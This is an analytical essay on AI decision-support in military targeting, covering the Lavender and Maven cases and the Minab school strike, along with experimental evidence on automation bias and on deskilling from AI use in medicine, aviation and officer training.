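Much of the public account of Lavender, an Israeli system, comes from an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Members of the U.S. Congress later placed the article in the record of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender used data about people in Gaza to rate how likely each was to be a militant, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike.

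Accounts of how people checked these recommendations conflict. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly making sure that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently, but it didn't say how long this typically took. Both accounts could be partly true, since busy staff can rush an examination that an army requires. Unnamed officers' accounts and an official denial can't establish how often that happened, but approval logs might show it.

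Abraham's sources also said that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender would have marked some 3,700 people wrongly. Checking only that a target was a man would have caught the women among them but none of the men, however long it took.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, presents Lavender as an example of excessive trust in AI, citing reports that operators treated its output as if it were a human decision. That may be right, but Abraham's sources said the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring staff to examine why the system had selected each person. If so, officers who accepted the lists were following policy, and a course on automation bias would have changed very little.

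### Maven in the war with Iran

*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that Maven ran Anthropic's language model Claude in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting at Central Command from weeks to hours. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said the time spent on lists of proposed targets had fallen from hours to minutes. The two figures probably concern different parts of the process, and neither shows how long an officer spent on each target or whether the number of mistakes rose.

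Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the command, said in a statement carried by the news aggregator Newswav that AI tools helped staff sift data in seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Humans may have made the final decision on every strike in the war, including the one on the school in Minab.

### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes, a UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that the school stood on the inner edge of a Revolutionary Guard compound and called for a war crimes investigation. The UN mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

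By March a preliminary American assessment had put the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). An official said the findings reached Central Command in April, according to a broadcaster's report carried by KEYT. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). By 23 October the Pentagon still hadn't published them, so most of what follows comes from unnamed officials, often second-hand.

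The error seems to have started in the data. According to a New York Times report relayed by Newswav, the Defense Intelligence Agency passed old records that showed the school building as part of the military base to Central Command, which prepared the strike. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. KEYT quotes an official as saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers. According to The Decoder, someone had written a note that the site was a school, but the military missed it.

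Bloomberg's sources said Maven then included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. This doesn't establish that the software caused the strike, because officers compiling the list by hand from the same records might well have included the school too. Maven could still have contributed if staff checked its recommendations less carefully than they would have checked a colleague's, and the sources said some personnel at Central Command trusted it too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision.

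Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform also contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If this is right, the rule-based part of the process worked, and the people supervising it didn't act on its alerts. Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have caught the mistake, but they never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

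Faster software may have made it harder to act on those alerts. If 600 entries on a target list are out of date and each takes 20 minutes to recheck, 20 analysts would need ten hours to recheck them all. They can do this while the list is being prepared if that takes days, but if it takes minutes, the rechecking is the only thing delaying the attack, and a commander in a hurry may want to skip it.

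Congress hasn't determined the cause. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held its own hearing on trends in military AI, gaps in the rules and possible policies, with witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Such testimony can support a general worry about rushed approvals, but it can't establish who approved this target or what they saw.

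Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts also want software to compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person, The Decoder reports. This is a good task to automate because comparing addresses follows rules and software can check every entry. But staff had reportedly ignored earlier alerts, so another alert may not help unless it blocks the strike until a named person has resolved it. Blocking would delay strikes, and some targets would escape.

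Armed forces also need to record what the software contributed. According to Tech Policy Press, the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. Without such records, a force can't keep the count of rejected recommendations that Richard and colleagues proposed.

### Which failures could training have prevented?

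The four cases involved different mixtures of failure. The entries for Gaza and Minab rest on press reports.

| Case | Rules | Data | Training | Command pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | An order to prepare could fire a missile | False identifications | Rote drills and little knowledge of the system | Guidance favoured fast, automatic engagement |
| Vincennes | No clear failure | Correct | The crew misread the display under stress | A battle under way and warnings of attack |
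| Lavender | Staff could accept names without a full check | About 10 per cent wrong | Unknown | Demand for many targets |
| Minab | Alerts did not stop the strike | Old records of the site | Too much trust in recommendations | Haste and missing specialists |

Better training would probably have helped most on the Vincennes, where the crew had the right information but needed practice in reading it during a fight. The Patriot director needed detailed knowledge of the system more than judgement about what mattered. At Minab, an officer with excellent judgement might have insisted on checking the old records, but only with enough time and a commander willing to wait. An armed force that wants its officers to catch such errors therefore has to limit how many targets it asks them to approve, as well as train them.

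## Do trained officers handle machine advice better than other people?

Unlike wartime cases, experiments can measure how often trained people misjudge a machine's advice, because the researcher knows the right answer and decides when the machine will be wrong. The most direct comparison so far found that American cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age. It provides much weaker evidence on whether the cadets were better at accepting correct advice.

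### Telling the two errors apart

In the usual design, participants answer a question, see advice, and may then change their answer. Suppose a participant identifies an aircraft as friendly and an algorithm identifies it as an enemy. One of them is wrong, and the participant can keep or change the answer, which gives four possible results.

| | Participant follows the advice | Participant keeps the first answer |
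|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |

Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988 are the usual wartime examples of the two errors, though the Vincennes crew may simply have misread their display.

Researchers testing this need to vary at random whether the advice is right, because if it were always right, someone who followed it blindly would look like an excellent judge. Counting how often people change their answers isn't enough, since a change may be a mistake or a correction. It also helps to include a human adviser, because someone who rejects right advice from people and algorithms equally often may just be confident rather than averse to algorithms.

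### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. Participants read that the adviser was either an algorithm or a human analyst, and either extensively tested or still in testing.

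Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after about 20 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with intermediate scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn argue that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little overestimate how well they understand it, and people who know a lot are aware of its limits. If so, a short introductory course on AI could make officers more likely to follow bad advice.

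The rise and fall is real but small, and it describes how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right. The most knowledgeable participants changed their answers even less often than the beginners, whom Horowitz and Kahn call averse to algorithms. By that measure alone, the experts would be the most averse. The appendix has better evidence for the experts. Among people who did badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that were corrections rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. However, few participants were near the top of the scale, so the figures for experts are the least certain.

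### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison covers advice from the algorithm in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's visible features against a guide.

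| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with advice from the algorithm | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Average score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background, from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The percentages for following wrong advice are shares of all trials, and the advice was right in about half of them, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups, and estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. An armed force that relied on the 3.9 per cent figure would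 expect its officers to follow about four in every 100 wrong recommendations, when the adjusted estimate is about eight.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. The civilians' answers hardly varied with the level of testing or the type of adviser. The paper gives higher overall rates of changing answers elsewhere, so the ratio is more informative than the exact percentages.

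Paying attention to testing is sensible, but the cadets in this experiment were responding to a description of testing that was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In service, that description might come from the company selling the software, so officers who respond to such claims need to see the test results behind them.

### Why did the cadets do better?

West Point may have taught the cadets to handle advice well, or it may have admitted people who already did. Nobody assigned participants to military training at random, and only 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part. The civilians also came from nine countries, and 57 per cent of them were women, compared with 28 per cent of the cadets.

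The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology and the average person still knows little about AI. The first reason is fair, but the second is harder to accept for university-educated people under 26, given how common chatbots became in those three years.

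Skill at the task could also explain the gap. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, while the cadets could rely more on their own judgement. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. This counts against the skill explanation, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

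The same adjustment also showed no sign that participants with more background in AI followed wrong advice less often, which is evidence against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. Cadets may have benefited from some other part of their education, such as practice in making decisions with serious consequences. To find out, an academy could give a course to a random half of its cadets and test all of them before and after.

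The experiment also didn't measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no alert. Participants saw every aircraft and had to classify each one. An officer watching a real screen may look only at the objects the software has marked, and never consider one it missed. Cadets who are good at questioning wrong labels may be no better than other people at noticing missing ones.

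### Did they reject right advice?

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets and civilians failed to follow correct advice almost equally often. They conclude that whatever made cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice. They acknowledge that some participants may have kept their own answers out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the algorithm.

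A bigger problem with the measure is that it seems to include trials in which the algorithm's advice matched the participant's first answer. The algorithm gave advice in four of the nine conditions, counting right and wrong advice together, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have received its advice about 524 times. That is very close to the 516 trials in the comparison. If so, a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, received the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would count as averse to algorithms.

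This could hide a real difference between the groups. If the advice was right in half the trials, cadets kept their first answer in about 89 per cent of those trials and civilians in about 90 per cent. The next table assumes that participants' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds.

| For every 100 trials with right advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already right | 77 | 52 |
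| First answer wrong, then corrected | 11 | 10 |
| First answer wrong and kept | 12 | 38 |
| Share of needed corrections rejected | 52% | 79% |

On these assumptions, the cadets were also much better at accepting right advice. The estimate is rough, because first answers under time pressure may have been less accurate than in practice, and a dozen trials either way would change the cadets' figure a lot. So the experiment can't establish that the two groups were equally averse to machine advice, but it suggests that cadets ignored a large share of the corrections they needed.

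### Experiments with other military personnel

Two experiments with Israeli military personnel also found more reluctance than blind trust. They were reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, and Shereshevsky (2026) describes the study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. According to the abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the 2,015 participants used a replica of a real targeting system. They were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information.

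Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but a laboratory doesn't reproduce the demand for targets that Israeli officers described during the war in Gaza. The participants' preference for human advice also doesn't show which strikes they should have approved. If more detail makes officers approve more of the software's recommendations, that is an improvement only when the recommendations are sound.

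An Australian experiment had clearer right answers. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in charge of a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and had to decide whether to shoot. Some strangers carried a weapon, and others a phone or a camera. The clips' labels, which were like those image-recognition software produces, were correct, incorrect or missing.

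Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The lack of detectable harm from incorrect labels is encouraging, but the trainees had room to benefit from correct ones. In one set of clips, they made many more wrong decisions when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, and suspect that this led some to ignore the labels altogether. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

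Senior officers' reported trust in AI also depends on how the system performs and how it is controlled. In October 2023, officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in a series of AI systems that the Army might use in a fictional war (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). The systems differed in nine respects, including precision, autonomy, regulation and the number of civilians killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the least precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. International regulation also increased trust. The lowest average, 0.47, was for systems that put the most civilians at risk.

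One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, earlier reported that service members generally questioned the value of working in teams with machines. These are statements about trust, and the same officers might behave differently if they had ten minutes to approve a list of targets. The low rating for systems that kill many civilians may also reflect disapproval of the deaths more than doubt that the machine would work as expected.

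### The better the machine, the less people check

The advice in the West Point experiment was wrong about half the time. An armed force wouldn't knowingly buy a system like that, and people may behave differently with a better one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

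A likely reason is that people check less when they have machine advice. In an experiment on prescribing medicines, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that participants with a decision aid spent less of their time viewing the information needed to verify a prescription. When the aid was wrong, participants who checked less also made more prescribing errors.

Some invented numbers show how this can cancel the benefit of better software. If a machine errs in a share $e$ of cases, and an officer checks a share $c$ of its answers and catches every error in them, the share of errors that get through is

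$$m = e(1-c)$$

If a machine errs in 10 per cent of cases and an officer checks 90 per cent of its answers, 1 error per 100 cases gets through. Suppose a new version errs in only 2 per cent of cases, but the officer comes to trust it and checks only 40 per cent of its answers. Then 1.2 errors per 100 cases get through, slightly more than before. The new version is safer only if the officer checks more than half of its answers, and that much checking is hard to justify to an officer who finds nothing wrong in 98 cases out of 100.

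Experience only partly protects people from bad machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and inexperienced ones' from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The West Point cadets were not given a similar run of correct advice that could have built their trust.

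They also had only one task at a time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices did this, and simple practice did not prevent it. An officer who did well in the aircraft test might do much worse while also answering a radio and tracking friendly units.

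### Training against both errors

Warning officers about automation bias can make them follow less advice, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose an officer disagrees with a machine in 100 cases and the machine is right in 80 of them. The table compares three hypothetical responses.

| Officer's response | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 90% of all advice | 18 | 8 | 26 |
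| After a warning, follows 50% of all advice | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Learns to follow 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The warning nearly halves automation bias but almost doubles the total number of errors. It prevents 8 cases of following wrong advice and causes 32 cases of rejecting right advice, so it is worth giving only if following wrong advice does more than four times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That might be true when choosing buildings to strike on a quiet day. It is less likely for a ship's crew under missile attack, because rejecting right advice could get them killed.

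*Check the box!* summarises earlier research which found that users who met errors during their first training session did more checking afterwards. But if a course contains only machine failures, officers may just learn to distrust the machine. They also need exercises in which the machine is right and their own first impression is wrong. Instructors should score accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice separately, because a test of automation bias alone would give a perfect mark to an officer who rejected everything.

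## Does automating routine work remove the practice that builds judgement?

Courses can teach officers to question a machine, but officers also learn a lot of their trade by doing it, and much of that work is routine. If software takes over the routine part, they may get worse at the hard cases that the proposal leaves to them. The argument for this is more than 40 years old and fairly convincing. Measurements of doctors and pilots have given mixed results, and nobody seems to have published comparable ones for military officers.

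### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the argument about people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Usually they also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

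Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skills fade without use. Experienced operators can move an industrial plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching the machine may perform like a beginner. But a machine usually hands over control because something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

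The operator will also know less about the current situation. People who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine must act without that feel for the process.

Watching the machine doesn't replace this practice. People can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Some managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

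Operators get less practice when an automated system rarely needs intervention, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. In the earlier worked example, the machine referred 16 unfamiliar cases out of 1,000. If ten officers share them, each gets fewer than two, and a better machine would refer even fewer.

In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) applied this reasoning to U.S. Army air defence. They warned that people who supervise a system without operating it tend to lose skill and lose track of the situation. They based the paper, a primer for commanders and designers, on existing research and did not measure how much skill soldiers had lost.

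### Officers who never learn to do it by hand

Bainbridge was also concerned about people who never acquire the skill. The operators of the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and she feared that later operators would lack the skills the plants still depended on. A major who wrote orders for ten years before switching to software may lose some of the skill but could probably recover it with practice, while a lieutenant who has used the software from the start would have to learn it from the beginning.

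Junior staff officers serve much of that apprenticeship by drafting plans and orders that someone more senior corrects. Suppose a captain has to plan a road move for 60 lorries, driving 100 metres apart at 30 kilometres an hour. The column is about 6 kilometres long, so it needs 12 minutes to pass a crossroads. The captain allows five, and a major sends the plan back. After a dozen such corrections, the captain can see that a timetable is wrong without working it out. If software writes the timetable, it will probably be right, the major will have nothing to correct, and the captain will learn much less. Some years later, as a major, the same captain will have to decide whether to approve a timetable when the software's map still shows a bridge that the enemy has destroyed.

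Armed forces mostly promote from within, so they might not notice the loss of practice for a decade. Until then, automation would look like a pure gain, because the majors checking the software's work would still have learned to do it by hand. A headquarters that automates saves time immediately, but its captains will have moved to other headquarters by the time their lack of practice causes problems. Individual commanders therefore have little reason to have people keep doing routine work for its training value, so the armed force as a whole would have to require it.

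### Moral skill and command intuition

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, extends the argument to moral skill. Following Aristotle, she holds that people become honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with guidance from someone already honest, until they know whom to tell, when and how. Soldiers learn restraint in the use of force in the same way. To be fit to override a machine's decision, a supervisor must have practised making that kind of decision and learned from mistakes. If machines make all such decisions, future supervisors will get no such practice. A veto doesn't solve this, because someone who watches dozens of drones and has a fraction of a second to object learns little.

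Vallor answers the objection that soldiers in combat rarely have time for moral reflection by arguing that moral expertise lets people see the right action quickly. She adds that even good rules of engagement need somebody who can apply them well. She accepts that whether a given technology causes deskilling is an empirical question, and that computers have also freed many workers from filing and copying to do more demanding tasks. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) makes a similar argument, predicting that autonomous weapons will make military personnel slacken and gradually lose virtues they normally acquire through repetition on the job.

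This argument applies more to forces fighting a long war than to forces at peace. In peacetime few officers make real decisions about lethal force, so they must get most of their moral practice from exercises and from leading their own soldiers. Targeting software needn't change either of these. In a long war, though, targeting staff make decisions about lethal force every day, and automation could take away a lot of their practice.

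In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) think AI erodes commanders' intuition, which the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. This ability takes some talent, but commanders develop it through education, experience and repeated independent judgement. In their view, commanders get used to deferring to AI recommendations, headquarters that share the same models overlook the same things, and political choices are hidden in the design of the software. Only the habit of deferring is strictly a form of deskilling, because even a commander in perfect practice could miss a political choice hidden in the software.

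Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice far less often, so the rate must depend heavily on the task. Neither result measures loss of intuition. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's argument for that loss is conceptual and based on Clausewitz.

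### Doctors who used AI

The best-known measurement of deskilling by AI comes from civilian medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors checked patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

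The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). On days with the software the rate was 25.3 per cent, also below the original unaided rate, though that gap could be due to chance.

These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and it seems unlikely that three months made them forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused and motivated without it. Whether people lose skill or attention matters for an armed force, because attention may return much faster.

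Something other than the software may also have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out almost twice as many examinations as before, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Most of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors. Their rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the men's dropped by 2.9 points, which could be chance. A group that starts with an unusually high rate often falls back towards the average anyway.

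A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Later unaided examinations | While doctors used AI on other days | After removal of the AI |
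| What counts as a success | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors, unaided | 28.4% before, 22.4% later | 28.3% before, 27.2% later |
| Less experienced doctors, unaided | Not studied | 31.9% before, 36.3% later |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but disappear some time after people stop using the software. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, although doctors may have improved for other reasons.

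If both results are right, the Polish one is more relevant to war, because a headquarters that loses its software to jamming or a cyberattack has to manage without it immediately, with staff who had been relying on it.

The Norwegian trial also found that help from AI doesn't necessarily teach people. The less experienced doctors' success rate rose to 39.5 per cent while they had the software, but the adjusted results showed no lasting improvement. Even these doctors had each carried out at least 100 examinations before the trial. Neither study followed people who had learned with AI from the beginning, so their results don't show what would happen to the lieutenant.

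### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two still practised at least sometimes with the main automatic aids off.

The pilots' ability to read instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, but they did much worse at the thinking parts of the job. All 16 had once learned to navigate using radio beacons, but none still practised it. Only one completed the simulated arrival, approach and aborted landing without a navigation error. Three went below the minimum altitude on the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading after aborting the landing. When the researchers made every airspeed reading false, all the pilots said something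 was wrong, but 15 came close enough to stalling to set off the stall warning.

Casner and colleagues didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who still navigated by hand, so they can't say how much skill the pilots had lost to automation. But they cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. The pilots' hand-eye skills lasted well, but their thinking skills deteriorated significantly. Planning an operation is more like navigating than steering, which suggests that staff officers could lose their planning skills without practice.

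No published study appears to compare officers' unaided planning or judgement before and after they start using automation. The closest case is the Patriot missile system, but the U.S. Army was cutting its crews' training at the same time, so the shootdowns can't be used to separate the effect of automation from that of reduced training. An army could measure the effect of automation fairly cheaply by giving staff officers the same kind of planning exercise, without software, before it introduces a tool and every year afterwards. It should also test new officers and compare their results with those of officers who had the same length of service before the tool arrived.

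### Which routine work teaches something?

Much routine work teaches very little, as Vallor's examples of filing and copying suggest. An action officer at the Pentagon doesn't gain judgement when an order spends a week in the wrong office. Bainbridge wrote that people develop knowledge of a process only by using it and getting feedback on whether it works. This suggests that a task is worth keeping for its training value if the officer has to predict something and then finds out whether the prediction was right. By that criterion, it is worth having officers estimate a battalion's fuel use before an exercise and compare the estimate with what the battalion burned, but not having them copy the figure onto a slide.

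Some old skills are also not worth keeping. An airline that never again needs radio-beacon navigation can let its pilots forget it. If a failure leaves only a few seconds to respond, Bainbridge would rely on a dependable automatic response, because a person couldn't work out what was happening in time. By that reasoning, a crew gains little from practising unaided shots at a ballistic missile. A planning staff that loses its software usually has hours to respond, so its skill at planning without the software is more worth keeping.

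In *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) studied which thinking skills flight planning requires and how they degrade. Experienced pilots said that novices should first learn to work out speed, time and fuel by hand, even though software will later do it for them, because this teaches them to estimate and to notice when an answer looks wrong. The captain's road timetable may still be worth working out by hand for the same reason.

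Supporters of automation can also reply that officers will spend the hours they save on better practice. Automation sometimes frees people to think. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which pilots using an autopilot planned in more depth when something went wrong with the aircraft, but in less depth when the problem was outside the aircraft and the autopilot was handling it. Casner and colleagues found that pilots were thinking about matters unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time under full automation and about 7 per cent when they flew by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, though less capable pilots may be more prone to mind-wandering. Higher headquarters may also take the time saved, as SCSP warned, so a force that wants better practice has to schedule it.

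### Keeping people in practice

The most direct remedy is to have people do some of the work by hand. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator where that wasn't feasible. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must keep up their manual flying.

Occasional practice by hand seems to help somewhat in preserving skill, at least for beginners doing a simple task. In one flight-planning experiment, 46 students with no flying experience planned a flight by hand, then had three practice sessions two weeks apart. One group practised by hand, another used software, and a third alternated between the two. When everyone planned by hand again, the software group had lost the most skill and found the task the most demanding. The group that had always worked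 by hand had lost the least skill, and the alternating group fell in between.

Practice must also vary. In Casner's experiment, pilots who had sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than pilots who had not, perhaps because airlines have pilots rehearse the same few failures. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, because trainers can't simulate faults they haven't thought of.

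Manual practice may cost less than it seems. In the earlier worked example, lost practice added 32 units of harm per 1,000 cases. Suppose the officers handled a tenth of the 980 familiar cases themselves. They err in 5 per cent of these and the machine in 1 per cent, so the added harm is

$$98\times(0.05-0.01)\approx 3.9$$

The benefits of the practice would offset its drawbacks if it prevented about an eighth of the loss, not counting the officers' time. Nobody knows whether a tenth is enough, and the balance looks much worse if errors in familiar cases kill people. Decisions about spare parts and road timetables are therefore better for practice than live targeting.

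A force can sometimes build practice into a safety check. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, describes how Australian artillery uses firing data from a computer but requires an independent manual check against maps and safety limits before firing. The check can catch errors, and it makes soldiers keep practising the manual method. The article doesn't report whether this improves their skill.

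Another remedy is for officers to decide before they see the machine's answer. Budzyń and colleagues recommend research on such "cognitive forcing techniques", which make people think before they accept advice. The West Point cadets gave their own answers first, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether the order helped. Deciding first can do harm when time is short. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. A captain with a day to draft a plan has time to decide and then check the machine's answer properly, unlike an officer with 72 seconds per target.

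The captain could then compare the two plans and explain the differences to the major, which would restore some of the correction that automation took away. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose similar measures for commanders: written accounts of their reasoning, staff assigned to challenge it, and records that note possible bias, with a fallback that works without computers. These proposals seem sensible but untested. Vallor would go further and automate only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, which would rule out automating much of the staff work that forces most want to hand over.

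Manual practice would be more useful if software chose at random which cases officers handled alone, because busy staff couldn't then keep only the easy ones. If the software also hid its own answers until officers had finished, the results would show how often they err without help and whether that rate was rising. A headquarters would be tempted to suspend the practice when it was busy, which in war is almost always, so its commander would need to set a minimum amount of practice in advance.

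## How can judgement be trained, and how well does the training work?

Practice by hand keeps officers at the level they have already reached, but the second half of the proposal is meant to make them better at decisions that no rule settles. Armed forces have tried to do this with paper exercises, simulators, mock battles and courses. Most of these methods are plausible, but few researchers have checked whether officers then decide better in situations the training didn't cover.

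### When experience produces sound intuition

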